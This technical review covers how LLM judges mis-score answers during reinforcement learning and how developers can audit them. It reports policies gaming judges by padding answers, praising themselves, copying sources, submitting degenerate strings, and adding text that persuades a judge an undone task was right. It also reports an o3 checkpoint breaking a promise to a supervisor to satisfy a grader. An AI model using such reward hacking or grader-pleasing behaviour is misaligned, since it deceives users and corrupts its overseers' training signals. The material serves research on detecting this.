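Programs make clustered errors too. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight math answers and found a correlation of 0.53 between the grader's errors within a group. At that level, eight verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the prompt. Clustering is not always harmful. If the grader wrongly rejects a whole group, the policy learns nothing from that group, so it learns nothing wrong. Errors do damage when they depend on something that differs between answers in the same group.

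A judge's error rates also change during training. Training favors the wrong answers that the judge accepts, so they make up a growing share of the remaining wrong answers. In the "double-checked" example, this raises the FPR from 0.1 toward 0.95 even though the judge stays the same. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more of a stronger model's errors, so the FPR can also rise as the policy improves.

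J measured before training therefore shows only which way training will push at first. To anticipate later problems, a developer has to look at each kind of wrong answer separately, including its exposure, which is how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

### False acceptances and false rejections

False acceptances generally do more harm than false rejections. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares the two at equal rates, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks when trained without either error. Wrongly rejecting 10% of correct answers during training lowered the average to 47.8%, while wrongly accepting 10% of incorrect answers lowered it to 46.8%.

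Rad and colleagues' two runs at J = 0.3 show the same pattern, with 16.0% for the grader that made only false rejections and 14.6% for the one that made only false acceptances. They link this to their formula for the late stage of training, but that formula favors the grader with no false rejections. The gap J / σ at the start of training explains the result better. If every problem had the model's initial pass rate of 12.8%, the grader with only false rejections would accept about 4% of rollouts, giving a σ of 0.19 and a gap of 1.6. The grader with only false acceptances would accept about 74%, giving a σ of 0.44 and a gap of 0.7. The real difference would be smaller, because the stricter grader accepts nothing in most groups of eight.

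False rejections and false acceptances differ more in their effects when the errors are systematic. A policy can learn to avoid a systematic false rejection, often while still answering correctly. In an extreme test by Egashira and colleagues, the grader rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, the other model filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. A systematic false acceptance rewards a wrong answer, so the policy can learn to produce it.

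False rejections still do harm. As that test shows, they can distort the form of the answers. If a grader rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't learn that subject at all. Gupta and Joshi also cite a case where fixing a math checker's false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

LLM judges tend to make the more harmful kind of error, accepting wrong answers. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) had models check their own solutions to olympiad math problems. The models caught only 9–13% of the wrong solutions, but 96–97% of the solutions they rejected were wrong. These figures imply a TPR above 0.99, an FPR of about 0.9 and a J of about 0.1.

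Xu and colleagues respond by training only on rejections. Their method makes rejected answers less likely, with larger updates when the grader accepts more of the group, and never directly rewards an accepted answer. Across five code, logic and math benchmarks, it raised the average share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for ordinary GRPO with the same graders. Part of the advantage may come from keeping the model's answers varied, which helps when only one of the 16 attempts has to be correct. On the olympiad problems, where the models graded their own answers, the method beat GRPO for the 4-billion-parameter model but not for an 8-billion-parameter one.

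A simpler remedy is to make the grader stricter, but when successes are rare, this adds many rollouts for each correct answer accepted. At a pass rate of 2%, a grader with a TPR of 0.9 accepts about one correct answer per 56 rollouts. If stricter grading halves the TPR, the grader accepts about one per 111.

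## What happened when models were trained against weak judges

An LLM judge makes errors that nobody has listed, and a policy trained on its scores learns them by trial and error. To see how the policy uses these errors, researchers train it on one judge's scores, then have stronger judges or people grade the same answers.

### The same policy under a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the most informative comparison. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and another on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. They then repeated both runs with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and changed nothing else. A panel of three reference judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics, but its grades never affected the reward.

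A developer who had tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge before training might well have approved it. On answers from the untrained policy, it agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects but costs much more to run.

Under GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. To measure how much of the new reward was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate:

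E = Σ wNU / Σ wN

Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 training steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if all three reference judges reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training judge begins to credit three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the reference judges unanimously reject only the first. The exploitation rate is then 5/10, or 50%. The measure tends to understate the problem, because one lenient reference judge is enough to keep a criterion from counting as exploited.

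They computed it on 300 test prompts in each subject:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weaker judge's medical run, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was for things the policy hadn't done. This rate covers only new credit, not the whole reward. It can rise simply because the policy has already learned the criteria it can meet, so the judge's mistakes make up more of what is left to gain. Whatever the reason for a high rate, further training then mostly teaches the policy to get credit without meeting the criteria.

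Training with the weak judge still helped for a while. GPT-4.1 graded the policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations using physicians' criteria. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved until step 200, when it scored 0.293, but by step 450 it had fallen to 0.277, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

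Training a larger model didn't reduce exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger models did earn higher scores from the panel. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the differences between runs could be due to chance.

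The panel consists of language models too, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did about as well, at just over 80. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, was only four to six points behind, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. But the experts had labeled ordinary answers from older GPT-4 models, and the gap became large once a policy was training on the weak judge's mistakes.

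### What the judges credited by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort the cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. In 36% of these cases, the judge gave credit for a compound criterion that was only partly met. The other cases included two more kinds of error.

In another 34.6%, the judge credited the answer with something it didn't contain. In the hotel example, the reply might include "We know how much a good night's sleep matters", and the judge would infer an apology. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge matched the criterion too loosely. It might accept a discount on a future stay as a refund for the second night, or give credit merely because the reply discusses refunds.

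GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and at every stage of training. So in these runs, the policy wrote more and more answers of the kinds the judges already misgraded, rather than finding a new way to fool them.

Those gaps remained even though the grading instructions told the judge to withhold credit if an answer missed any part of a criterion. Such a warning is therefore no substitute for splitting the criterion into separate parts.

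### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

Using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge removed most of the undeserved credit, but it could only apply the rubric it had. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel of three judges pairs of medical answers, one from the untrained model and one from the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

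The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The answers had also become 2.8 times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on whether a statement was true or on leaving something out. Adding material was therefore the easiest way to raise the score, and the number of false claims rose with the number of claims. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% among those that reward content and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% among the rest.

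The comparison without the rubric wasn't neutral, however, because the judges were instructed to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. A patient might care more about completeness than a judge following those instructions would. The drops in factual correctness and relevance are harder to excuse. The evidence that the rubrics' balance caused these changes is only correlational, because nobody retrained the policy with more weight on errors.

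A better judge reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. But even the best of the four trained models won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version when judges compared them without a rubric.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Measuring exploitation takes three expensive judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap, which compares how the policy writes with and without access to the rubric.

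For each of 300 prompts, the policy writes ten answers with the rubric in its instructions. The software then computes the average log-probability per token of those same answers twice, once with the rubric in view and once with only the prompt. The gap is the second figure minus the first:

Δ = average log π(answer | prompt) − average log π(answer | prompt and rubric)

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is −0.3, so hiding the rubric makes each token about 26% less probable on average. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric. The gap closes if training teaches the policy what the rubric asks for, but stops closing or widens again if training only teaches it to exploit the judge.

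In each of the four main runs, the gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The training judge's own reward kept rising almost to the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop early. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping where the gap was smallest would have lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping where the training reward peaked. That improvement is small, but measuring the gap takes little compute.

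The comparison works because the policy could already do much of what the rubric asked when the rubric was in view. Even the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could read the rubric, higher than any trained version scored without it. If the policy couldn't do a task even with instructions, there would be no good answers to compare against. The gap also can't reveal faults that the rubric omits. A policy that pads its answers to satisfy the rubric will look more and more like one that has read it.

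### Similar agreement scores, opposite results

GPT-4o-mini was a visibly worse judge than GPT-OSS-120B before training began. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that judges that look almost equally good beforehand can still produce very different policies.

They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the source of correct scores and had it rate answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to give the same ratings. Some of these judges gave a score at once, while others reasoned in writing first. Each judge supplied rewards for three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the results on 1,000 new prompts. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100 so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

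| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Policies as GPT-OSS-120B graded them |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | High scores |

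Every policy eventually earned close to the maximum score from its own judge. When that judge didn't reason, the policy's scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose at first and then collapsed. Using a larger judge only delayed the collapse. Rubrics raised the 14B judge's agreement above that of every other judge in the table, but the policies trained against it still exploited it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the collapse either.

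The best-scoring policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, left users' tasks undone and added text to persuade the judge that this was the right response. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. A developer who checked only the scores would have missed it, because the last two rows look like a success.

The trick also worked on judges that weren't used in training. Arena-Hard is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the harder prompts. Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy with a judge that compared pairs of answers, and it came close to o3 on both sets by a similar method. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI,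 so this doesn't establish that the same text would work on every company's models.

Liu and colleagues had expected some of this, and their judge's prompt already contained rules against answers that try to influence the score. They rewrote the prompt several times to target the trick they had found, but it still raised the scores that GPT-OSS-120B gave.

A likely explanation is that the judges that copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning also copied its blind spots, so a policy that learned to exploit those judges could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B. If so, even a strong reference judge is a poor check on a training judge it helped to create.

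These policies' scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, probably when the policies began using the trick. Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs ended after fewer than 500 steps. Steps aren't equivalent across experiments, but a flat exploitation rate under a strong judge doesn't guarantee that the rate would stay flat in a longer run.

### Planting a bias to see when the policy finds it

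With a real judge, it is hard to say which bias the policy exploited or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer shows a given habit and 0 if it doesn't. The four habits were using particular words, using a particular format, offering blessings, and praising the answer itself. The bonus is large, given that Wang and colleagues count a rubric score above 0.5 as a success. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on general instructions and on health questions, with one habit per run. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B judged the answers against the rubric, and another checked them for the habit.

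Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking, with the total reward rising while the rubric score fell or stayed flat. The policy never adopted blessings in the instruction task or the special format in the health task, perhaps because it hardly ever produced them there.

Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus has clearly inflated the reward and the habit is common among the top-scoring answers. They wanted to know why some habits caught on sooner, so they looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking. For each habit, they divided its odds among successful answers by its odds among unsuccessful ones. A ratio above 1 means that the habit tended to accompany good work. The last column gives the trained model's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the instruction runs and on HealthBench for the health runs:

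| Task | Habit with a bonus | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | | | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | | | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
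| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

In both tasks, models learned habits earlier when those habits tended to appear in good answers. This is probably because rewarding good answers also reinforces whatever else they contain, so the habit becomes common before the bonus has much effect. There were only six runs, but the order held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus, and it gives developers some basis for predicting which exploit will appear first.

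Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. In both tasks, the policy that praised itself ended up scoring below the untrained model, which scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that the harm depends on what kind of work accompanies the rewarded feature. Because the most damaging hack appeared last, a few hundred steps without hacking at the start of training are little evidence of how bad the eventual hack will be.

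How fast a habit spread after that depended on how easily the model could produce it. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each habit, it produced the particular words every time but the format only 66% of the time. In training, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the top-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. Larger, more capable models would probably produce difficult habits more easily, so those habits may spread faster in them.

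Arena-Hard scores didn't reveal the damage here either. The self-praising model from the instruction runs followed instructions far worse than the model trained without any bonus, yet it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the other model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also favors self-praise.

They also tested whether a language model could find when hacking began from the training logs, without knowing which habit earned the bonus. An agent that compared early answers with late ones, then narrowed down the period, came within 20 steps of the reference date in five of the six runs and was 82 steps late in the other. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. A steady increase in self-praising answers is much easier to recognize than a single one, which can look harmless.

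### Copying the source to look faithful

Judges have a different weakness when they score retrieval systems, which find relevant documents and pass them to a language model to base its answer on. The judges often score faithfulness, meaning whether the documents support what the answer says, and usually do so without a reference answer. A sentence copied from a document is perfectly faithful even if it doesn't answer the question.

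Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models on easily computed measures of word overlap that stood in for such judges' criteria, and the models learned to copy. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the untrained models stated the correct answer 51% of the time. The policies from the system's own training software averaged 21%, although a faithfulness judge would rate their copied text highly. Across twelve retrained policies, more copying went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.74). A policy kept its accuracy when it gave its answer before the copied text.

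The reward here came from word overlap, so this isn't quite a case of training against an LLM judge. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) comes closer. Its reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker found to be supported by the documents. Training with GRPO raised the share of copied text in Qwen3.5-9B's answers from 38.8% to 72.8% and shortened the average answer from 74 words to 14. The checker may have judged all of those sentences correctly, but as with Mahmoud and colleagues' incomplete rubrics, the problem was what it was asked to check.

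Obvious fixes can fail or make gaming worse. When Nagori added a penalty for bad formatting, a common defense against gaming, the rate of verbatim copying reached 99%, compared with 27% with text clean-up alone. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, penalties for copying and for drifting from the starting model only moved the policy to other shortcuts.

The averages can also hide the problem. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used judge score, returned no result for 28–41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the untrained models' answers to the same questions. The average leaves those answers out, so the share of unscored answers is worth plotting beside it.

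### How far small models are a guide

Most of these policies are small by current standards. Wang and colleagues used one model of 4 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues used three of 4 to 8 billion, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* reports its copying result for a 9-billion-parameter model. Only Mahmoud and colleagues repeated an experiment at different sizes, and their largest model had 32 billion parameters.

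A larger, more capable policy can earn more of its reward by doing the task well, and the larger models in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment did get better scores from the panel. But a larger policy can also produce more elaborate tricks. Liu and colleagues' result is more worrying for large models, because an 8-billion-parameter policy fooled a 120-billion-parameter judge. The exact rates and step counts shouldn't be applied to a frontier model, but the result does show that a policy doesn't have to be large to exploit a much stronger judge.

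### Reward-seeking

A policy can exploit a judge without having any concept of one. Training may just have rewarded a habit, such as skipping difficult tests. A separate concern is that reinforcement learning might teach a model to work out what its grader will reward and do that, even when its user or developer wants something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organization, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

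Reward-seeking is hard to observe, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks saying that graders reward finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy read the reverse. They then put both copies in a situation where the model had promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and couldn't finish its task without it. The difference between the copies shows how far the model follows the grader:

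| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise, believing graders reward completion | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These are internal checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The same trend appeared on average across 14 evaluations of harmless coding-style choices, though its strength varied between them. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the differences changed much less. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

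*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues' shorter account of the work, describes a user asking a late checkpoint for a random odd number when a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

The o3 run wasn't an experiment with weak judges, so it can't show that they cause reward-seeking. A more direct hint comes from two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had deliberately trained to reward-hack. For the one based on GPT-OSS-120B, the average difference on a coding-style test was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less. A flawed judge that rewards enough hacking may therefore affect a model's behavior beyond the training task, but two models deliberately trained to hack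 are weak evidence for that.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) independently applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not reproduce the trend. This was a course project on one model family, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that RLVR automatically produces reward-seeking.

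The difference could have several causes. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with the amount of reinforcement learning and with a model's understanding of its own situation, and Olmo 3 probably had less of both. The tasks and graders also differed. Separating these causes would require training runs that differ in only one respect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could make such comparisons more precise.

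## Auditing a judge before and during training

As the runs with GPT-4o-mini showed, a judge can agree well with stronger judges before training and still reward the wrong things during it. A useful audit therefore measures the judge's errors on the policy's own answers, one criterion at a time, and then looks for answers that would fool the judge. The steps before training, in order, are:

1. Fix the judge's model version, prompt, rubric and settings, because changing any of them can change its errors.
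2. Sample answers from the exact checkpoint that will start training, using the training prompts and the same sampling settings.
3. Have at least two experts label every criterion without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's.
4. Compute the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) for each criterion, and how well the experts agree among themselves.
5. Give the judge empty, off-topic and nearly correct answers, and measure how often the policy writes anything similar.
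6. Repair what failed and repeat the measurements on new answers.
7. Write down the rule for stopping the run.

### What the experts' labels can establish

The answers used to audit a judge have to come from the policy itself because a judge's error rates depend on whose answers it reads. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that calibrating a judge on one model's answers and reusing the result for another distorted the estimates even when the judge's error rates differed only moderately between the models. The distortion was greatest when the aim was to compare the models. Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one with a single calibration carries the same risk.

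Labels cost less than people tend to assume. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, three experts scored 50 answers against rubrics for $221 in total, about $1.50 per answer per expert.

The experts' agreement with each other limits what the audit can show. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

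In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which grades answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts (kappa 0.82). The judge agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64). It was clearly worse than a second reviewer, and its main error was accepting answers the reviewers rejected. *BLUEX v2* calls leniency the preferable bias for a benchmark that ranks models, but it is usually the worse bias for a reward.

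Sometimes the experts often disagree with each other. For *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a system that writes weather reports, three meteorologists labeled the same 100 claims as supported, refuted or neutral. Any two meteorologists agreed on only 46–57% of the claims. The judge agreed with individual meteorologists on 37–63%, so it looked about as good as an expert. But an FPR based on these labels would depend heavily on which meteorologist supplied them. Most disagreements involved the neutral label, which suggests that the labels needed clearer definitions before anyone measured the judge.

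Replacing the experts with stronger language models doesn't solve this. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two LLM judges decided whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labeled 31 mostly difficult cases. On the 25 with clear labels, each judge matched the people 19 times. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25, and 5 of those shared answers were wrong. The cases were chosen for their difficulty, so they don't give the judges' overall error rate, but they show that two judges can agree and both be wrong. The problem is worse for matters of taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other on the quality of answers about culture, but only 58% and 66% as much on two more subjective rubrics.

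### Why overall agreement is not enough

Suppose experts label 400 replies to the hotel complaint on three of the rubric's criteria. The figures here are invented:

| What earns the points | Deserved points the judge gave | Undeserved points the judge gave | Agreement | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering the refund | 245 of 250 | 6 of 150 | 97% | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Apologizing | 378 of 380 | 14 of 20 | 96% | 0.99 | 0.70 |
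| Not blaming the guest | 356 of 360 | 20 of 40 | 94% | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 96% of all verdicts, but it gives credit for an apology to 70% of the replies that don't contain one. Overall agreement is high despite these errors because nearly all of the starting policy's replies do apologize. Once training begins, the policy loses little reward by leaving out the apology, so replies without one may become more common.

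The last row describes an error and has a negative weight, so the response earns the points when the judge answers "no". *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reverses the verdicts on such criteria before computing the rates, so that a positive verdict always means more reward. Without that step, a judge that missed an insult to the guest would be counted as making a false negative, even though the mistake affects training in the same way as a false acceptance.

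Published error rates need checking too, because some papers divide by the wrong total. Mahmoud and colleagues report a "false-positive rate" of 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini in medicine. This adds up to 100% with their figures of 6.8% for false negatives and 82.9% for agreement, so all three are shares of all verdicts. The false-positive rate is the share of unmet criteria that the judge accepted. If 70% of the criteria were unmet, it would be 10.3/70, or 15%. If only 30% were unmet, it would be 34%. Gupta and Joshi repeat the 10.3% in their survey without correcting it. A quick test for any such table is whether agreement and the two error figures add up to 100%.

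### How many answers to label

The FPR depends only on bad answers, so the number of bad answers determines how precisely an audit can measure it. Suppose the judge accepts none of 300 bad answers. If its true FPR were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so we can be 95% confident that the FPR is below about 1%. In general, when a judge accepts no bad answers, the 95% upper bound on its FPR is about 3 divided by the number of bad answers.

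| Bad answers labeled | Wrongly accepted | 95% upper bound on the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 300 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

An FPR limit of 1% is reasonable for a hard task. In the earlier example with a 2% pass rate, the grader correctly accepted 18 of 1,000 rollouts, and even an FPR of 1% would make it accept about 10 wrong ones as well. Estimating the TPR takes fewer labels because it doesn't have to be near a limit. If the judge accepts 90 of 100 good answers, its TPR is probably between 0.82 and 0.95.

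These bounds assume independent answers. Rollouts from the same prompt tend to share errors, so the 300 bad answers should come from as many different prompts as possible. If they came in groups of eight from each prompt, and the judge's errors were as strongly correlated as those of the math checker Xin studied, they would provide about as much information as 64 independent ones, and the bound would rise to almost 5%.

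When bad answers are rare, random sampling wastes the experts' time. In the hotel example, only 5% of replies lack an apology, so finding 300 would take about 6,000 labels. Sampling the judge's acceptances and rejections separately takes fewer labels. Suppose the judge accepts 9,700 of 10,000 replies. Experts label 500 of the accepted replies and find 10 without an apology, which implies about 194 among all the accepted ones. They label 150 of the 300 rejected replies and find 135 without an apology, which implies 270. The estimated FPR is then 194/(194 + 270), or 42%, from 650 labels. This estimate is imprecise, since finding 10 in 500 is consistent with an FPR of about 26% to 57%, but it is precise enough to reject the judge.

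Many rubrics are written for a single prompt, so no criterion appears 300 times. Auditors can instead group similar criteria, such as those that require a particular fact, a warning or the absence of an error, and compute the rates for each group.

### Looking for answers that fool the judge

A random sample of today's answers can't reveal how the judge would treat answers the policy rarely writes. For that, someone has to write bad answers on purpose and run each kind on several hundred prompts. For the hotel task, a basic set would be:

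| Probe | Example |
|---|---|
| Degenerate | An empty reply, a single bracket, or the words "Thought process:" |
| Claim of success | "This reply apologizes and offers the correct refund." |
| Off-topic | A good reply to a guest with a different complaint |
| Near miss | A good reply with the refund changed to a discount on a future stay |
| Padding | A reply that repeats every fact in the prompt and offers nothing |

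The near misses should be based on mistakes judges are known to make, such as giving full credit when an answer meets half of a compound criterion. The audit should also include degenerate answers, because some good judges accept them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested judges on 471 math problems, giving them a reference answer for each. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 84.7% of the problems, while Qwen3.8-27B, another recent model, never did. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal such flaws. A small judge built specially for checking answers had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the policy's own answers but accepted the brace on 63% of problems. The model it was built from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but accepted the brace on only 13%.

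A fixed list of probes will miss flaws specific to one judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched each judge's own likely outputs for short strings to use as answers. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, it found strings that the judge accepted more than 90% of the time.

### Exposure: which flaw the policy will find first

Most judges will fail some probe, and fixing every flaw may be impossible. To decide which one matters most, Lyu and colleagues use exposure, the measure mentioned earlier that combines how often the policy produces a pattern with how often the judge accepts it. Multiplied by the number of rollouts per training step, it gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step:

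rewarded exploits per step = rollouts per step × propensity × FPR

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and the FPR here is measured on that pattern alone. Suppose a training step has 256 rollouts, the policy writes "the answer is correct" instead of a solution 1% of the time, and the judge accepts this 80% of the time. The expected number of rewarded exploits is then 256 × 0.01 × 0.8, or about 2 per step. If the judge always accepts a lone brace, but the policy writes one only once in 2,000 answers, the expected number is 0.13. The false claim therefore has about 16 times the exposure of the brace, although a test of the judge alone would rank the brace as more dangerous.

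To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on math problems, using seven judges. The policy almost never produced any of the 14 patterns they studied, so they first taught it the patterns with a short round of SFT. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages between runs so that the frequent patterns weren't always the ones the judge scored highly. They recorded their predictions before training.

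The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the one with the highest FPR in only 6, and the most frequent one in only 2. Six further runs had just two planted patterns, which made up 3–3.8% of the examples in total and were chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

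The experiment also roughly indicates how much exposure is dangerous. In the main runs, the policy never learned to exploit a pattern that started below 1.92 rewarded exploits per step, and each pattern that took hold had first earned between 234 and 804 rewards. The example above, at about 2 per step, is therefore just frequent enough to be dangerous in a 300-step run. At 0.5 per step, the policy would still collect 500 rewards in a 1,000-step run, so the expected total over the run is probably a better guide than the rate.

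All the exploitation happened on hard problems, even though some patterns on easy problems had exposures of up to 9.4. An accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, where successes were rarer, but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The audit should therefore sample the hardest training prompts separately.

Even in this setting, exposure does not account for how often the judge accepts the policy's other answers. A pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than those. In one run, Lyu and colleagues blocked the leading pattern and expected a fake system message to replace it. The judge accepted that message 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all answers, so the message had almost no advantage and never spread.

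Measuring propensity requires only samples from the policy and a program that recognizes the pattern. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples for each set of problems. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 independent samples, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence. At 256 rollouts per step, that means fewer than 0.2 rewarded exploits per step on average, even if the judge always accepts the pattern.

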